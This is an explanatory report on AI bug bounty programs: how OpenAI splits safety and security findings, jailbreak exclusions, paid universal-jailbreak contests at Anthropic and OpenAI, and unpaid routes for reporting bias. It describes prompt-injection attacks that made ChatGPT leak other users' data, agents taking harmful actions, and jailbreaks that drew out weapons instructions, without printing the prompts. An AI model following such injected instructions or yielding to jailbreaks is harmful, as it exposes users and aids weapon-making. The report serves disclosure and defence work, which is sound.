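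OpenAI's announcement clearly states that flaws letting people use features or data beyond their permissions belong in the security bounty, although Quinn lists them among the findings that the safety program rewards. The distinction works well in simple cases, such as getting a paid feature for free, which exceeds the user's permissions, or opening 1,000 free accounts, which may give each account only what it is allowed. It is less clear where to report a trick that uses those accounts to get around a limit on free use, since the person exceeds their permissions even though each account stays within its own.

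### Jailbreaks and the case-by-case clause

The new program keeps OpenAI's 2023 exclusion of jailbreaks, except in private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risks. OpenAI's examples of ineligible findings are mild and include getting a model to use rude language or return information that is easy to find with a search engine.

These examples leave a gap between trivial jailbreaks and those the private campaigns cover. OpenAI first says that jailbreaks are out of scope, then excludes "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact". The second statement seems to imply that a bypass with such an impact might be eligible. A jailbreak that gave a fraudster effective help with a new kind of scam might have that impact, but OpenAI could still reject it under the first statement.

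A finding in this gap has the best chance under the case-by-case clause, which allows OpenAI to reward flaws outside the three groups if researchers identify both a direct path to user harm and discrete steps to remedy it. Suppose a protection for teenagers in ChatGPT stopped working whenever the user switched from a phone to a computer. The fault wouldn't expose anyone's data, but it could harm a teenager, and programmers could fix it without changing the model. A reworded version of an old role-playing jailbreak would be less likely to meet the requirement for discrete steps.

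The clause might also help researchers who report invented package names. OpenAI applied the test from its 2023 security rules to the similar report about invented repositories. Under the safety program, a researcher could argue instead that Codex exposes its user to malware and that a check on unfamiliar packages would reduce the danger. OpenAI might not accept this argument, since it could still regard the invented name as a hallucination.

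The demand for a repair extends beyond this clause. According to ITPro, every qualifying issue must come with clear recommended steps or mitigations, because OpenAI wants to "reward for bug fixes" and can't pay for general suggestions. In 2023, OpenAI used the fixability argument to exclude model safety issues as a class. Now a researcher can answer that argument in an individual report, for example by proposing that Atlas ask for confirmation before it sends a message to everyone in the user's address book.

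That is fairer, but it leaves much of the work to outsiders who can't see how OpenAI's systems are built. Someone may prove that a product is dangerous without knowing which component should change. Ordinary bounties value suggested fixes, but a report of stolen data is useful without one. OpenAI would get more from the program if its staff treated the proposed fix as a starting point and worked out the details themselves.

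### A middle category

OpenAI has not changed the definition of a security vulnerability in its CVE policy. The safety program therefore puts ban evasion and agents' harmful mistakes in a middle category, where OpenAI will pay for findings without having to call them security vulnerabilities. Much as in a conventional bounty, researchers must show a reproducible fault in a current product and suggest a fix, but they can show material harm instead of a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

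For prompt injection, the program mostly changes the label, and for general jailbreaks it changes almost nothing.

Researchers don't have to choose the right program for every report, because staff from both programs review submissions and may reroute them "depending on scope and ownership". This could prevent mistakes like the one Anthropic's program made when it classified Rehberger's data theft report as a safety issue and closed it within an hour. At OpenAI, the same classification should send the report to another team instead of ending the review.

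Rerouting doesn't help if the first reviewer thinks no real breach occurred. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a case in which prompt injection made ChatGPT leak other users' health and personal information. OpenAI's program reopened the report, accepted it at Bugcrowd's highest priority and paid $2,000. Bugcrowd lists the flaw as fixed. Uzonyi calls the earlier handling a "triage failure" and the underlying difficulty the "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem".

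An invented medical record and a leaked one can look identical, and reviewers have to tell them apart before choosing whether a report belongs under safety or security. OpenAI could do this with its logs, so its reviewers should check where the text came from before they decide that a report is about a hallucination.

### What a researcher gains or loses by the label

The safety label lets researchers be paid for findings that would otherwise have earned nothing, including evaded bans, leaked reasoning and harmful agent actions. SecurityWeek reports that bypasses of OpenAI's protections against abuse can also qualify. The label is less attractive for a finding that could have gone to the security bounty.

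The safety program's early payments were similar to the security bounty's. Quinn found that the safety program had rewarded two reports within days of its launch, paying an average of $500, while the security bounty had averaged $590.95 over the previous three months. Two payments are too few to show how OpenAI values safety findings, and the security average includes payments for many minor flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reported that the security program had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023.

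The difference is much greater for serious findings. At launch, the safety program paid at most $7,500, while an exceptional security finding could earn $100,000. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI raised its ordinary security rewards in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and bonuses can bring the total for an exceptional finding to $172,000. If the safety maximum is still $7,500, the security maximum is nearly 23 times as high.

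The November changes do not appear to have changed the scope of either program. Pogorelec describes larger payments, a multiplier for high-quality reports, a loyalty program and short campaigns to test new features, but no change in which findings qualify or in the safety program's rewards. When OpenAI (2026) updated its biology program that July, it still listed the safety and security bounties separately.

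The label can also affect what the public learns. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to security flaws in software it distributes, and it offers to credit the researcher in any advisory it publishes. Suppose a hidden instruction lets an attacker run programs through a copy of Codex on a developer's computer. The flaw could receive a CVE number, which other companies' security teams can track, if OpenAI treats it as a technical security flaw, but OpenAI's CVE policy excludes it if the company treats it as model behavior. A reward from the safety bounty doesn't by itself determine whether a flaw can get a number, because the exclusion depends on the kind of flaw.

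Researchers who find a prompt injection that steals data therefore have good reason to argue that it is a security vulnerability, even though OpenAI lists such attacks under safety. They would not need to argue this if OpenAI adopted Google's practice of paying the higher reward when a finding fits both categories.

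## Paid searches for jailbreaks, and where other excluded reports go

OpenAI's public bounties exclude most jailbreaks, but in a private program it offers $50,000 for one that passes a fixed test. Anthropic has made similar offers since 2024. Both companies want universal jailbreaks, mainly ones that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. People who find an ordinary jailbreak, or notice that a chatbot treats men and women differently, can usually report it only by email or through a feedback button.

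### Rewards for universal jailbreaks

The table lists the main programs.

| Start | Company and model | Test | Reward | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ten questions | Up to $15,000 | 183 participants, no universal jailbreak |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Eight levels | $55,000 shared by four teams | 339 participants, one universal jailbreak and one borderline case |
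| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Universal jailbreak on weapons topics | Up to $25,000 | Apparently none |
| September 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Ten questions | Up to $25,000 | Apparently none |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Five questions | Up to $25,000, later $50,000 | Apparently none |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onward | A set biosafety challenge | Up to $50,000 | Apparently none |

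Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced the first of these programs, which tested a safeguard that the company had not yet released. Anthropic already had a private bounty for safety problems in its released models. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios that many earlier bounties had excluded jailbreaks, although people broadly accepted that every deployed model was "jailbreakable to some extent".

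The safeguard was a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, which block dangerous content. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on written rules about what Claude may discuss. Under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

Participants received ten forbidden questions and could use any jailbreak. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if Claude gave a detailed answer to all ten. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, or about 16 hours each. According to VentureBeat, none of them found a universal jailbreak.

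HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the next challenge, in February 2025, in which participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with a demonstration version of Claude that used the new classifiers. This time, one team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one, while two other teams needed several separate jailbreaks. More people took part than in the first program, and the test was different, so the results don't show that the safeguard had become weaker.

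Anthropic reports that the first generation of classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. If each attack had an independent 4.4% chance of working, someone who tried 20 different attacks would still have about a 59% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.956²⁰ ≈ 0.59). The average can also be low even when a single method works nearly every time. A bounty for universal jailbreaks is a good way to look for such a method.

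In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered a larger reward for breaking an updated version of the classifiers. That program ended on May 18, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people found on social media or other public sites, if the jailbreaks revealed information about biological threats.

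OpenAI announced its first biology program, for ChatGPT agent, in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got all ten biology and chemistry questions answered in a new chat without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts could earn $10,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions from ten to five and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex. Having fewer questions may have made the test easier to pass, though the newer questions may have been harder. If a prompt gets each question answered 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass a ten-question test in about 11% of attempts and a five-question test in about 33%.

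In July 2026, OpenAI turned its temporary contests into an ongoing program and doubled the top reward. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether it raised the reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find or because it considered them more dangerous.

### Why these jailbreaks qualify

These programs avoid several problems that make jailbreaks hard to handle in an ordinary bounty. Anthropic's participants attack a particular safeguard, which its developers can improve without retraining all of Claude. This partly answers OpenAI's 2023 argument about fixability. The set of questions is also fixed, and the model should refuse all of them, so the correct behavior is settled in advance.

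Because of the pass mark, a researcher who gets one forbidden answer in fifty different ways still fails, though OpenAI may pay something for partial success. For GPT-5, only the first complete success earned the top prize, so the company didn't have to pay repeatedly for variations of the same prompt.

Vetting participants reduces the number of reports and limits how many people work with dangerous material. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts must sign a nondisclosure agreement.

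A test this narrow can miss important failures, since a jailbreak that gets nine of the ten questions answered might be as dangerous as one that gets all ten. The test also doesn't measure how many harmless questions the safeguard blocks, so a filter that refused everything would pass.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the secrecy. OpenAI's agreement makes all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential, while Anthropic's bars participants from discussing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they have been fixed. They think it is unclear whether a researcher could warn a second company whose model had the same weakness. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They also want companies to publish their criteria for grading jailbreaks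 and let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

Their proposal seems reasonable because a company can publish the number of successful attacks without helping anyone repeat them. Anthropic's first two challenges are good examples.

Researchers can also earn money from organizations that don't make the models. In October 2026, Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

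### An open but unpaid program for cyberattack jailbreaks

Anthropic is less secretive about jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how an alleged jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch in 2026. Anthropic concluded that the industry lacked a consistent way to judge jailbreaks, according to Quartz (2026).

When Anthropic restored access, it opened a program on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. The program pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other companies whose models are affected.

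Anthropic also published a draft severity scale, from 0 for findings that are only informational to 4 for critical ones. The rating depends on these factors:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer is rated 0, whatever the other factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Google's 2023 criteria similarly excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible.

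On the last factor, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0, while a public one gets the full score. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but if Anthropic used the scale to set rewards, researchers would earn more for publishing a jailbreak than for keeping it confidential.

### What happens to a report of bias

None of these programs would accept a report that an AI assistant is biased. Suppose a teacher asks an assistant to write reference letters for boys and girls with identical school records, and it tends to praise the boys for their ability and the girls for being helpful. This could affect who gets a job or a university place, but nobody has attacked the assistant or stolen any data.

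The teacher would need many pairs of letters, written from requests that differ only in the student's name, to show that this was more than chance. If the boy's letter gave more praise for ability in 7 out of 10 pairs, that would be weak evidence, because an unbiased assistant would favor the boy in 7 or more pairs 17% of the time. For 65 or more out of 100 pairs, that chance would be only about 0.2%.

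Microsoft has the clearest place for such a report. The teacher could use the same portal as security researchers and select "AI derived harm". Microsoft lists eleven categories of content issue.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Harmful uses, with information that is not readily available to the public |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content meant to deceive |
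| Election integrity | Distorted or invented information about elections, meant to mislead |
| Sexual content | Sexual violence, exploitation or graphic material |
| Hate speech | Hatred, violence or discrimination directed at people because of characteristics such as religion or disability |
| Self-harm | Content that encourages suicide or self-injury |
| Inciting violence | Threats, praise of violence or calls to carry it out |
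| Inappropriate language | Offensive, profane or abusive language |
| Fairness | Unequal treatment, biased outcomes or worse service for some groups |
| Malicious uses | Content that makes harmful or illegal activity much easier |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Material that depicts, promotes or facilitates abuse |

The reference letters fit the fairness category. Microsoft decides whether a content issue is in scope for investigation but doesn't rate its severity. It considers the depth of the answer, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. So it can accept both a swear word and a bias that affects thousands of job applicants without saying which is more serious.

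*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's public form for reporting content with 11 other systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. The content form has six to nine required fields, while OpenAI's form for security vulnerabilities has four. Someone reporting bias may have to provide more information than someone reporting a vulnerability, even though the content form, unlike the security form, offers no reward and no route to publication.

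Anthropic asks people to email enough detail for its staff to reproduce the problem. Google and Meta rely on feedback tools inside their products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback button, which let them label an answer as "Offensive/Unsafe" but gave no acknowledgment. Google also has a form for reporting content that may break the law, but does not guarantee that it will act on a report.

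A feedback button is a particularly poor way to report bias because it applies to only one answer. Each reference letter might look fine by itself, and the bias would be visible only when the letters are compared. The teacher can send all the pairs together in an email or a detailed form.

### What companies promise in return

The table compares the routes for content reports, such as one about bias.

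| Company | Route | Payment | Acknowledgment or deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content form | None | None stated | No route provided |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | None | None from the button, and no guarantee of action from the form | None stated |
| Microsoft | The portal for vulnerabilities | Normally none | None specific to content issues | None specific to content issues |
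| Anthropic | Email address | None promised | None | The bounty's terms cover only vulnerabilities |
| Meta | Feedback tool | None | None stated | None stated |

Security researchers can usually expect more clarity about when they'll get an answer. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI set a timeline for responding to vulnerability reports.

Researchers who report a jailbreak by email may not hear back from a person. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, which makes the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Someone may have read the report, but Barton-Cooper had no way to find out whether anyone was fixing the problem.

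Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may be afraid of creating evidence against themselves. If a company records that it knew about a danger, someone harmed later could use the record to argue that it was negligent. There is no direct evidence that this fear explains any particular company's silence, but it is a good reason not to leave acknowledgments entirely to companies' discretion.

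Legal protection matters more to a jailbreaker than to the teacher, because trying to get weapons instructions breaks most companies' usage policies, while asking for reference letters is ordinary use. The safe harbor in Anthropic's bounty rules is for people who research and disclose vulnerabilities. The rules don't specify whether it also covers jailbreaks, and they contain no promise about account bans.

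### The case for treating other flaws like vulnerabilities

In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a proposal led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, argued that AI companies should extend many of their practices for security reports to reports of other flaws. More than 30 AI researchers supported it, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. They wanted outsiders to be able to report bias and false answers as well as security flaws.

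Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes three recommendations. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow rules that protect users' safety and privacy. Companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith. A central organization would pass reports to every affected company and keep a public record of what each had done about them.

The central organization is especially important because the same flaw can appear in several models. If companies train their assistants on similar text, a bias in the reference letters one assistant writes may also appear in another's. At present, the teacher would have to find and fill out a separate form for each company.

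Longpre and colleagues later built FLARE-AI, a tool that creates one report and can send it to several organizations. They consulted 49 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The tool accepts any flaw that could violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The teacher could therefore report the letters without proving they were a security vulnerability.

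FLARE-AI doesn't solve the problem of companies that ignore reports. Only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports from it when *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI's release in July 2026.

### Volume, disputed standards and dangerous evidence

Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that a system that accepts every flaw could be flooded with submissions whose prompts or answers differ only slightly, and suggested using software to group similar ones. Grouping would work well for reworded jailbreaks, but staff shouldn't dismiss repeated reports of bias as duplicates, because a hundred similar complaints from different people may be the best evidence of a pattern.

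People also disagree about how a model should behave. Most would object to the reference letters, but they may differ on whether a joke is offensive or an answer about politics is balanced. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of a reportable flaw depends on such judgments. Severity is also hard to assess, because slight flattery may do little harm to one user but a lot across millions. FLARE-AI therefore has separate questions about harm to individuals and harm to society.

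Possessing or sending sexual images of children may be illegal, even if the images are artificial and intended as evidence for a report. Microsoft's security team can't accept such reports and directs people elsewhere. FLARE-AI asks about this material at the start and tells users which authorities to contact. Of the 12 existing systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such material.

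Weapons instructions pose a similar problem, because a more complete report is more useful to anyone who steals it. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally. A company could reduce it further by asking for a redacted description first and then arranging a secure way to send the rest.

These are good reasons to limit what people submit and to sort reports carefully, but they don't justify leaving reports unacknowledged. A company can acknowledge a report without paying for it or agreeing that the model is at fault.

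### Bounties for bias

Some organizations have run bounties for bias. Twitter held one in 2021 for its photo-cropping algorithm. The winning entry showed that the algorithm favored faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Queer in AI, a group that supports queer researchers, later organized a bounty for bias against queer people.

More recent programs cover language models. Piao and colleagues report that the travel company Skyscanner gives researchers sample questions for testing its AI for bias. They also found that some companies introduced rewards in 2024 specifically for issues such as bias or the misuse of generated content.

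Organizers of a 2024 event at the hacking conference DEF CON tested a way to settle disputes about what counts as a flaw. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received documents explaining what the model was supposed to do and what they could test. They had to support their reports with valid statistics, and an independent panel resolved disagreements.

The teacher's report would suit this format well. If the documents stated that reference letters should not depend on a student's sex, the teacher could submit the 100 pairs as evidence. If the company replied that the letters were expected model behavior, the panel could decide whether they matched what the company had promised.
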